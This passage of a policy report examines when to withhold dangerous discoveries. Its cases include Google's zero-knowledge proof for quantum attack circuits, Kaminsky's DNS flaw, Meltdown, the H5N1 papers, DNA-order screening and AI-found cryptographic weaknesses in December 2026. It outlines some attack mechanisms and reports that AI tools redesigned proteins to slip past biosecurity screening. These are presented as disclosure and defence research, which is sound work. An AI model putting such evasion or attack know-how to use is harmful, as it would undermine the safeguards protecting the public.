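Schrottenloher credits the idea to an earlier paper by a Google team, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were designing an algorithm for a different problem, fitting polynomials to data, and needed a compact way to do the same sort of division. Gidney, who co-wrote that paper, writes that his team knew all along that anyone could work out the method behind the proof by reading the team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and that he had not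 expected the secret to last the year.

### Where the work stood by November 2026

Google's announcement also led to a public contest. On 30 May, Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, launched ECDSA.Fail, which invited anyone to improve a point-addition circuit and ranked the entries on a leaderboard. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote Google's paper, helped organise it. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people took part, mostly by directing AI agents.

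| Date in 2026 | Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million at most | Withheld |
| March | Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million at most | Withheld |
| June | Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published |
| July | Leading contest entry | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Published |
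| September | The July entry, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Published |
| November | Leading contest entry | 1,227 | 0.72 million | Published |

The contest set a slightly easier task than a real attack, because one of the two points was known in advance. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the July entry to the harder task, which required 11 more qubits and about 30 per cent more gates. The adapted circuit still used fewer gates and fewer qubits than either of the circuits that Google had kept secret.

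Other researchers worked outside the contest. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, reduced the number of logical qubits to 835, using roughly 70 million gates for each addition. For a complete attack, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, use a September design with 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates as their baseline. Google's nearest equivalent had needed up to 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Guang and colleagues also show how to split the attack into 102 shorter runs of 11.9 million gates each, which could work on a less reliable machine. Better circuits than Google's were publicly available to download eight months after Google withheld its own.

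### Gidney's case against the scheme

On the day Schrottenloher's paper came out, Gidney congratulated him and called the zero-knowledge approach a mistake, saying, "We should just publish openly." He thinks the approach had negligible benefits and that three problems would have made it fail even without his team's earlier paper.

One is attention, because people become curious when you say you have a solution and won't share it. Gidney argues that quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest supports his argument, since it began as a direct result of Google's paper. But attention doesn't explain how the secret was broken. Schrottenloher was already an expert on this problem and had helped write a paper, published earlier in 2026, that described an attack with only 1,100 qubits and more than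 100 billion gates. The crowd contributed later, by improving a method that was already public.

The first entrants in the contest knew that a much better circuit existed and exactly how good it was, and the paper by Khattar and colleagues was public. Yet Long and colleagues find no entry that used the log-and-replay method until Schrottenloher had explained how to apply it to elliptic curves. Entrants using the older method of division cut the qubit count from 2,715 to about 2,000, while the new method brought it down to 1,168. However, Schrottenloher's paper appeared only days after the contest opened, when few people had joined, and Long and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this early period.

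Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and he mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open statistics problems after mistaking them for homework. The dates are better evidence. Khattar and colleagues' method had been in print since October 2025, and nobody outside Google is known to have applied it to elliptic curves during the next five and a half months. Then Google announced its result, and Schrottenloher applied the method to elliptic curves within two months.

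This fits the expected effect of confirmation, but it is only one case. People might instead have been searching at a steady rate since October, with the announcement making no difference. For a steady search at the rate that best fits the observed timing, the likelihood of a first success at that time is inversely proportional to the time taken. The timing is therefore at most 7.5/2, or 3.75, times as likely if the search began with the announcement as if it began in October. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should give at most a 79 per cent probability to the search having begun with the announcement.

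Schrottenloher learned more than that a solution existed. He notes that Babbush and colleagues' paper made the high-level structure of the attack explicit, including its use of the standard form of Shor's algorithm rather than a "compressed" version. This detail meant more to him than it would have to most readers, because he and his colleagues had just used the compressed version. He learned from Google's disclosure that the standard form led to far fewer gates. The names on the paper, which a zero-knowledge proof does not hide, were also a hint, because several of those researchers had published a new way of doing division a few months before.

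The proof, the figures, the outline and the authors' names became public together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The earlier paper seems to have mattered most, because it contained the step that other experts had missed. Confirmation probably gave Schrottenloher a reason to reread it. If the method had never been published, he would have had to invent it, and the secret might have lasted much longer. Gidney doubts this, and the speed of later progress supports his view. But those improvements built on a published design, so they don't show how quickly people would have found the first design themselves.

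Gidney's third problem is physical danger. A zero-knowledge proof reveals who holds a secret, and criminals or governments could then beat that person until they give it up, which cryptographers jokingly call "rubber-hose cryptanalysis". Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to publish such a proof if quantum computers able to run the attack already existed. Nobody has reported any threats in this case, and the circuits were of no immediate use to a thief. The danger comes from being known to hold a secret, however the holder proves it. It ends when the secret is published or somebody else finds it, so Schrottenloher helped Gidney in this respect.

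No one has reported learning anything about the circuits from the proof itself, so its zero-knowledge property seems to have held. Everything useful to a rival was in the statement, the accompanying paper or the library.

### Verifying warheads

Zero-knowledge methods have better prospects in arms control. Suppose the United States and Russia agree to dismantle some warheads. Inspectors need to know that the containers hold real warheads, not steel dummies, but neither country will let the other look inside.

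In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using neutrons to verify that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. An inspector fires a beam of neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through. Those counts alone would form a picture of the warhead's insides, so the host secretly loads each detector in advance with the opposite of that picture, giving it a high count where few neutrons will arrive and a low count where many will. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the inspector sees a blank image, whereas a dummy leaves a visible pattern.

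The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector brings in a reference warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and only then does the inspector decide which set goes with which object. A set loaded to suit the dummy has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where it would reveal the cheating, and repeating the test makes undetected cheating very unlikely. The simulator is trivial here because the inspector knows beforehand what a blank picture looks like and could have drawn it himself.

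The inspector verifies that one object matches another, which is useful for a treaty but doesn't help a bomb designer. Russia has known for more than seventy years that American hydrogen bombs work, so an inspection that confirms this reveals nothing new. The remaining secrets are design details. Wellerstein doubts that either country has much to learn from the other's designs, but he gives some reasons to hide them anyway. An enemy who knew a warhead's exact composition might work out how many neutrons would disable it in flight, and exact quantities of plutonium or uranium could lead a third country to a new line of design.

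In the 1940s, some people who wanted to end secrecy about the atomic bomb argued that governments couldn't keep general principles secret, because any scientist might discover them, but could protect particular designs, which depend on engineering choices that outsiders can't easily predict. Zero-knowledge proofs suit design secrets, because an inspector can't deduce a warhead's dimensions from the fact that it is genuine. They are less suited to hiding a method of division, which an expert may well deduce from the fact that it saves 500 qubits.

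### When such a proof protects

A developer that has found an attack can stay silent, publish the method, or prove that the attack exists while withholding the method. To compare these choices using the search model, let L be the yearly rate at which rivals collectively find the method, and let D be the number of years the defenders need to make themselves safe. If L is constant, the chance that a rival finds the method before the defenders are safe is 1 − e^(−LD), so the developer wants LD to be small.

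Compared with silence, a proof raises L, because rivals learn that the search is worthwhile, and should lower D, because defenders take the threat seriously. LD falls only if the proof speeds up the defenders by a larger factor than it speeds up the rivals.

Suppose that under silence the rivals' rate is 0.1 a year and the defenders take ten years. The product is 1, which gives the rivals a 63 per cent chance of finishing first. If a proof triples the rivals' rate and cuts the defenders' time to three years, the product falls to 0.9 and the chance to 59 per cent, which barely justifies the proof. If it makes the rivals ten times faster and the defenders still take three years, the chance rises to 95 per cent. In warhead verification the proof leaves L unchanged, so even a small benefit justifies it.

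Publishing the method gives it to rivals at once. If a developer publishes only a proof, the probability that rivals don't find the method before the repair is finished is e^(−LD), using the higher discovery rate. Withholding the method therefore makes sense only if it has a fair chance of staying secret that long. Google's target for changing its cryptography is 2029, almost three years after the announcement. If rivals find such a method about once every two months, the chance of it staying secret until then is less than one in ten million. One case is a poor guide to the rate, but even if the true rate were ten times lower, the chance would be only about one in five. For a 90 per cent chance, the method would have to be one that the whole field would take an average of 26 years or more to find after learning that it existed.

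Withholding also has drawbacks. Trail of Bits notes that other researchers can't build on a result they can't see, and that defenders often need the technical details. It says a zero-knowledge proof can convey urgency but can't replace eventual disclosure. If there is almost no chance of keeping the secret, withholding brings only these drawbacks, which is more or less Gidney's conclusion. This reasoning leaves out one point in Google's favour, which is that an attacker also needs a quantum computer. The secret therefore only has to last until somebody has built one or the defenders have finished, whichever comes first. Either policy could be harmless for years as a result, although the secret would not last any longer.

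A developer can improve its odds of keeping a method secret by choosing carefully which claim to prove. Cryptocurrency users needed to know that an attack now took roughly a tenth of the computing resources, but not the limit of 1,175 qubits, from which Ryan worked out where the saving must be, or the figure of 4.5 qubits per bit. Google could have proved a looser claim, such as 1,500 qubits and 100 million gates for the full attack, and left out the scaling. The warning would have been nearly as strong, and rivals would have had less to check their ideas against. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms.

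## Warning defenders without helping attackers

Because attackers read warnings too, people who look for software flaws usually practise coordinated disclosure. They tell those who can fix a flaw, give them an agreed time to do so, and inform the public afterwards. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025 it also began a trial of naming the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. In July 2026 the NSA and its partners issued joint guidance on setting up coordinated disclosure programmes.

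A warning that leaves out the method is worth the risk only if defenders can act on it anyway. People who only have to install an update can act without knowing the method. The programmers who write the update need the omitted details, and the update may then reveal them, because anyone can compare the program before and after, as Soviet readers did with the two versions of the Smyth Report. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues automated this comparison for five Microsoft programs and often had a working attack within minutes.

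### Kaminsky's thirteen days

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name like example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Anyone who could forge DNS answers could send a bank's customers to a fake copy of the bank's website.

When a DNS server needed an address, it sent out a query with a random number between 0 and 65,535 and accepted the first answer that repeated the number. A forger had to guess the number before the true answer arrived. Engineers had known this for years but thought such an attack would be slow, because after a failed attempt the server stored the true answer, often for a day, and didn't send the query again during that time. Kaminsky realised that a forger could make the server look up names that didn't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, and so get a new attempt every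 time. The server could accept a forged answer within seconds, and that answer could also redirect all later queries about example.com to the forger's own computer.

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so nearly every maker's software had it. On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on a repair. Servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels, so a forger would have to guess the port as well as the number. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had recommended this years earlier, and his own DNS software already worked this way. The repair was good for secrecy because it made all guessing harder and didn't point to Kaminsky's particular trick.

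Microsoft, Cisco and other makers released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious but withheld the details. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained it at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. Some of them doubted that he had found anything new, so he described the flaw by phone to two sceptics, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, who then vouched for it.

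On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess about the flaw on his blog, though he was not a DNS specialist. He argued that banning public speculation was pointless because attackers would be working on the problem in private anyway. His guess was essentially right. Ptacek's company, Matasano, had prepared a full explanation to publish later, but it appeared on the company's blog the same day. Matasano soon removed it, but others had already copied it. Working attack code appeared two days later, and by the end of the month attackers had redirected some AT&T customers in Texas.

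So the secret lasted 13 of the planned 29 days. Kaminsky had put a test on his website, and in the first days after the announcement 86 per cent of the servers that visitors tested were vulnerable. Shortly after the leak the figure was 52 per cent. People who run such a test probably also patch sooner than others, so the share of vulnerable servers across the whole internet was probably higher. But many operators patched their servers in that time without knowing what the flaw was.

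Dullien knew more than that a flaw existed. He knew that it was in DNS, that it affected everyone's software and so had to be in the design, and that random ports made it harder to exploit. Kaminsky could hardly have hidden any of this, because operators needed to know what to patch. The flaw had stayed secret for months while only Kaminsky and the software makers knew.

### Meltdown and Spectre

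A repair can reveal a secret flaw before anyone publicly warns of it. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in speculative execution, a technique in which a processor saves time by running instructions before establishing whether it should. The processor discards the results of instructions it should not have run, but they leave traces in its fast memory. A malicious program can use those traces to work out data it has no permission to read. Researchers later named the main forms of the attack Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018.

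Developers of the Linux operating system work in public, so they had to repair Meltdown in full view. They presented the change as a defence against a lesser problem, which was plausible because researchers at Graz University of Technology had published an early version of it for that purpose. But outsiders noticed that senior developers were hurrying the change through even though it slowed computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting his company's processors. In explaining why they did not need the change, he mentioned speculative access to protected memory, so attentive readers could tell where to look for the flaw.

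The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw. The next day a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced the attack, and the companies announced it six days early.

The AMD engineer had a good reason to ask for the exemption, since the change would have slowed his company's machines without making them safer. But anyone giving defenders exact instructions has to tell them who does not need to act, and that information is also useful to an attacker.

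The secret had still lasted seven months, nearly as long as the companies had planned, partly because they told very few people. Intel did not inform the US government's cybersecurity agencies before the news broke, and some smaller cloud companies had to start their repairs after the flaws were public.

These flaws had been in processors for about twenty years, yet several teams found them independently within months of one another. The Graz researchers and a German company, Cyberus Technology, both found Meltdown, and the American cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. Another researcher, Anders Fogh, may have drawn their attention to the idea in July 2017, when he published an account of his own failed attempt at such an attack.

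### How often two people find the same flaw

If rivals would soon find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret protects defenders only briefly. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often this happens.

*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other software. It found that someone else independently discovered between 15 and 20 per cent of them within a year, at least twice the rate in earlier studies. For Android, the figure was 20 per cent within 90 days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year, and that the flaws remain secret for 6.9 years on average.

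An outsider has about a 1 in 70 chance of finding a given flaw during a 90-day embargo at RAND's rate, and a 1 in 5 chance at the Android rate. Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws each study covered. Companies pay rewards for flaws in popular software, so many people search the same programs with the same tools and often find the same flaws. Owners of a private stock of flaws have reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Both studies also miss any flaw that a second finder kept secret, so the true rates are higher.

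The Android figures suggest that some flaws are rediscovered quickly, while most are much harder to find. The share of flaws with a second finder reached 20 per cent after 90 days but was only a little above 21 per cent after 120. A flaw that nobody else has found in its first few months is therefore likely to go undiscovered by others for considerably longer.

These studies measured how quickly people find flaws that nobody has announced. People presumably find flaws faster after a public warning, as Kaminsky's experience suggests, but no study of this size has compared announced flaws with unannounced ones.

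The figures also predate AI models that can find flaws in large numbers, and there seems to be no comparable rate for flaws found by AI. That rate might well be higher, because developers who run similar models on the same software are likely to find similar flaws. CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, forecast that the hacking abilities of restricted AI models would be widely available within the year. For a flaw that a leading model finds easily, the time until other people have an equally good model may be a better guide than either study from 2017.

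### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Software makers can often fix a flaw in a program within weeks, but when the weakness is in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm, users have to replace the algorithm, which takes years.

AI companies had already disclosed some less dangerous results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. One halves the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but does not break the full cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published both attacks in full on 28 July. No working system used HAWK or the weakened AES, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. The company then asked what researchers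 should do if a model found an attack that did have immediate consequences.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), AI companies and the US government had been privately discussing unexpectedly fast progress on such attacks since the summer. The NSA and two other US agencies issued a joint public statement on 2 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement describing their part (Anthropic, 2026).

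| Who | Disclosed | Withheld | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2 December | AI companies have made discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | Which algorithms, and the nature of the discoveries | An immediate and widespread threat |
| NCSC, 3 December | The discovery is new and valid | Which algorithms, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer | An immediate threat; a link with Anthropic's lattice research |
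| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Each separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery | An immediate threat; any effect on the post-quantum standards; a link with the lattice research |

The post-quantum standards are algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand quantum computers. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some kinds of lattice, but the attack would need an impossibly large quantum computer.

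Each exclusion leaves a rival fewer targets to search. The weaknesses are in mathematics, so the rival does not have to look for programming mistakes. They affect algorithms in use, so it can ignore proposals like HAWK. It can also rule out the post-quantum standards and another widely used standard that press reports named as unaffected. If the rival starts with ten equally plausible targets, and each needs its own search lasting four years on average, as in the earlier example, finding the weakness takes an average of 40 years of work. If the exclusions remove six targets, the average falls to 16 years.

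But defenders needed most of these exclusions. They needed to know that the fault is mathematical so that they wouldn't wait for a patch, and they needed the assurance about the post-quantum standards to know where to move. Without that assurance, a vague warning two days after Anthropic's lattice paper might have scared people away from the algorithms they were supposed to adopt. Defenders can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak, because the new standards replace all the older methods that a quantum computer threatens.

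The NSA also gave more detailed, and riskier, advice to the operators of classified and military networks. It told them to remove several encryption methods and suggested stopgaps for systems that could not yet switch (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The day the advice came out, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods the NSA had flagged with those it had not, and published a guess at the target in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). Nobody with access to the findings has publicly confirmed his guess. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not say in the advice that the flagged methods are broken, and that none of them is approved for these networks anyway. Some of the advice may therefore just have repeated old rules. Even a correct guess at the target would be much less useful to attackers than Dullien's guess about DNS, which included the method of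 attack.

Unlike Google's statement about its quantum circuits, the December statements gave no performance figures. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the dates of their discoveries, which would have helped rivals estimate how hard the work was. If the two companies found the same weaknesses, the dates might also have provided the first evidence of how soon one AI company finds what another has found.

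### Whether defenders can move in time

Defenders had a head start because post-quantum cryptography existed before the warning. The White House had already told US agencies in a June memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems and said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations forward to the first half of 2027.

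How long the method has to stay secret depends heavily on these dates. Suppose rivals find it at a rate of 0.3 a year. A company that finishes moving in six months has a 14 per cent chance of being too late, while an organisation that takes four years has a 70 per cent chance. Schneier (2026), in *AI's Cryptography Breakthroughs Present a Danger—and an Opportunity*, recalls that companies like Microsoft needed a decade to replace one outdated algorithm. For some data it is already too late to move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to decrypt it later. That information will be protected only if the method stays secret until the contents no longer matter.

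Vague warnings also make defenders' work harder. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST said very little, while the experts who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret. The most informative source was the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. People without the details had to rely on hints and rumours. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems, and cites a recent failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the damage network changes can do. The NCSC's confirmation helped with trust, much as Ptacek's had for Kaminsky, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the NSA.

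The announcement probably persuaded few well-equipped rivals to start searching. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued in September that AI might break public-key encryption, and AI models had been solving famous mathematical problems for months. The search was also cheap. Anthropic estimated that each of its July attacks cost about $100,000 in computing. In the search model, a low cost and a large prize make the give-up threshold very low, so even a sceptical AI company had reason to try.

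The announcement may have more effect on how long a rival persists. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, it gave up and said there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. They had to tell it several times to look for difficult new ideas before it found the attack. A rival whose model gives up in the same way now knows that it may be worth telling the model to keep trying.

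### The dispute over a pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request came some weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has since disputed such reports. In their joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause, the companies say they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models, and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

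Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that people who find dangerous weaknesses should disclose them carefully and give defenders time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not keep adversaries from finding the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement, and Schneier agrees that a pause is not a solution, because freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones.

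This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a pause would keep an attack from ever being discovered, but a weaker one to the fear of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work, and a company that has not developed an attack has no attack to steal. An adversary that might take three years to find the attack alone could copy it from a poorly guarded computer next month.

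The harm a pause would do to defenders depends on which research stops. Defenders already know that they should abandon the older algorithms, so a better attack on one of those would only make the change more urgent. They would lose much more if companies stopped testing the post-quantum standards, because a flaw in those would mean that everyone was switching to vulnerable algorithms. Goldwasser's argument is strongest for this testing. Defenders would lose little from a pause limited to research that turns known weaknesses into practical attacks.

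Both sides also have their own interests. The AI companies want to keep developing their models. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it benefits from weaknesses that few others know about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

### The H5N1 papers

In biology, a warning can reach people long before they can protect themselves. Making a vaccine takes months, and distributing it to a whole population takes longer.

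H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. It does not spread easily from person to person, and in 2011 some virologists doubted that it ever could. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had produced a different virus that could also spread this way. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

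In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. By then Fouchier had already announced the central finding, so the board could keep only the method secret.

The objections to redaction were partly about defence. Laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and vaccine researchers wanted the details too. Sceptics replied that monitoring was too patchy and slow for this to help much. Governments could also control outbreaks in poultry and stockpile vaccine without knowing the method, once they knew that such a virus was possible.

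The board wanted qualified scientists to get the full papers, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and US officials could not find a workable legal way to share the details selectively. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu researchers, favoured full publication after a delay. The following month the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its position, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

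The philosopher Vincent Müller argues in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (2006) that if every use of a piece of information would be wrong, spreading it is wrong too. The H5N1 papers had good uses as well as terrible ones, so they fell outside this category. The board had to weigh those uses against each other without reliable estimates of either.

Nobody has reported any misuse of the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because misuse would be very rare either way. The months of argument made the papers far more famous than ordinary virology papers, and anyone who followed it learned which details the experts considered most dangerous.

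### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that a warning can interest attackers comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001. He describes its contents in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). In an April 1999 memo discussing chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce.

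American officials had said such things in public. In November 1997 the Secretary of Defense, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax might threaten a city. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because officials suggested through their warnings that biological weapons, already a familiar idea, were a promising choice.

The memo is a single document, and its author may have exaggerated. Al-Qaeda had already shown an interest in unconventional weapons by trying to buy uranium in the early 1990s. Any militant group could also have noticed, without American warnings, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda later recruited a scientist and started setting up a laboratory, perhaps encouraged by the warnings, but they could not give it the skill it lacked, and it isn't known to have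 produced a biological weapon.

Cohen's audience could do very little with his warning. Officials who wanted vaccines or better hospitals could have made their case to the people who controlled the budgets and put less emphasis on how easy an attack would be.

### Screening DNA orders without publishing the list

Some defences in biology work without warning the public. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, many of which check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before making the DNA. A complete list would help an attacker, especially if it included little-known hazards. But every company needs some way to check its orders against the list, and customers don't want to reveal their research to whoever keeps the list.

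SecureDNA, a non-profit project that biologists and cryptographers developed, tries to keep both sides' secrets. Ordinary hashes would not be enough. Many genetic sequences are public, so anyone with a hashed list could hash all of them and see which ones matched. SecureDNA therefore uses a code that depends on a secret key, which it divides among several servers so that none of them holds all of it:

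1. The DNA company's computer cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one.
2. The servers apply their parts of the key to the disguised pieces without seeing what they are.
3. The company's computer removes the disguise, which leaves a coded version of each piece.
4. A database that holds the hazards in the same code reports any matches.

The scheme checks orders against the list without revealing the list to the company or the order to whoever runs the database. Someone who wants to test guesses about the list has to send them to the servers, which can limit the number of queries. A customer whose order is refused can still infer that something in it is on the list, so companies also need to check who their customers are. The scheme covers only orders placed with companies that use it, and most screening has been voluntary.

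The screening software can have flaws of its own, which can be patched much faster than a population can be vaccinated. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the DNA for them. They privately told the US government and the makers of the programs, who worked on a patch for months before the paper appeared in *Science*. The patched programs caught most of the redesigned sequences. The researchers gave the sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent body that shares it only with people it has vetted. Nobody had been able to arrange such vetted access for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

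## When announcing progress deters a rival and when it spurs one

People who warn about a danger usually accept the drawback that rivals will hear them too. Other developers announce their progress because they want investors, customers or rivals to hear about it.

In *Innovation and Communication* (1983), the economists Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter considered a firm that has made progress on an invention and needs outside money to finish it. Investors can't tell whether the firm's research is as good as it claims. The firm can convince them by publishing part of what it knows, but this also gives that knowledge to its competitors.

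Suppose the project is worth 40, investors who know nothing about it value it at 20, and the firm needs to raise 10. The firm has to sell half the project, keeping a half worth 20. If it publishes enough to show how good the project is, competitors benefit and the project's value drops to 34. But investors now accept 10/34 of it for their money, and the firm keeps 24. Publishing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the project's value by less than 10. A firm that knows less can't easily copy this, because to look equally good it would have to publish nearly everything it knows. So in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model, the firms that know the most also reveal the most.

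### Discouraging a competitor

A firm may also announce its progress to make a rival give up. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, note that announcing a pending patent can deter a follower but also gives it information.

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, works out when the deterrent is worth using. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Working harder brings breakthroughs sooner, but each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. Kocourek begins with a race in which the firms can see each other's progress. With a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a yearly cost of half the square of the success rate, his equations give these success rates per year:

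| The firm's own position | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival succeeds, a firm still at the start slows down by more than a quarter. A firm that has already had its first breakthrough speeds up by almost half, because the two are now level and the next success wins.

In practice, firms seldom see each other's progress. Kocourek therefore also lets a firm prove that it has had a breakthrough without giving away any technology, as Samsung did when it released a video of a folding phone. This report calls such proof confirmation. It slows the rival down only if the rival has not yet had its own breakthrough. If the rival has had one, the news makes it work harder, and it can keep its own position secret while knowing the leader's. A firm therefore reveals a breakthrough immediately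 only when breakthroughs take a long time, because the rival is then probably behind and likely to stay there. When breakthroughs come quickly, neither firm ever reveals anything. In intermediate cases, each firm would like the other to reveal first. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) have since studied when such news makes a rival stop.

Both firms in this race know that they can get the patent eventually, so they learn from an announcement only who is ahead, which discourages the firm that is behind. A rival that doubts the project is feasible also learns that it can be done, which encourages it to compete. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that convey both things and find that firms disclose them when the discouragement is stronger. That condition is hard to meet in the search model used earlier, where a rival that is certain of feasibility stays out only if the leader has left it less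 than a fifth of the prize.

When feasibility is in doubt, a leader may do better by saying nothing. Song and Zhao model a race whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves this stage can publish the solution for a reward, but publishing also reveals it to the competitor. Firms that succeed early publish, to collect the whole reward before the competitor finds the solution too. Firms that succeed later keep quiet, because a competitor that hasn't solved the stage or heard of a solution is close to giving up. So the leader is least willing to confirm that the problem is solvable when the news would affect the rival most. Choi's conclusion that one firm's success encourages the other doesn't hold in this late period, because the other firm never learns of the success.

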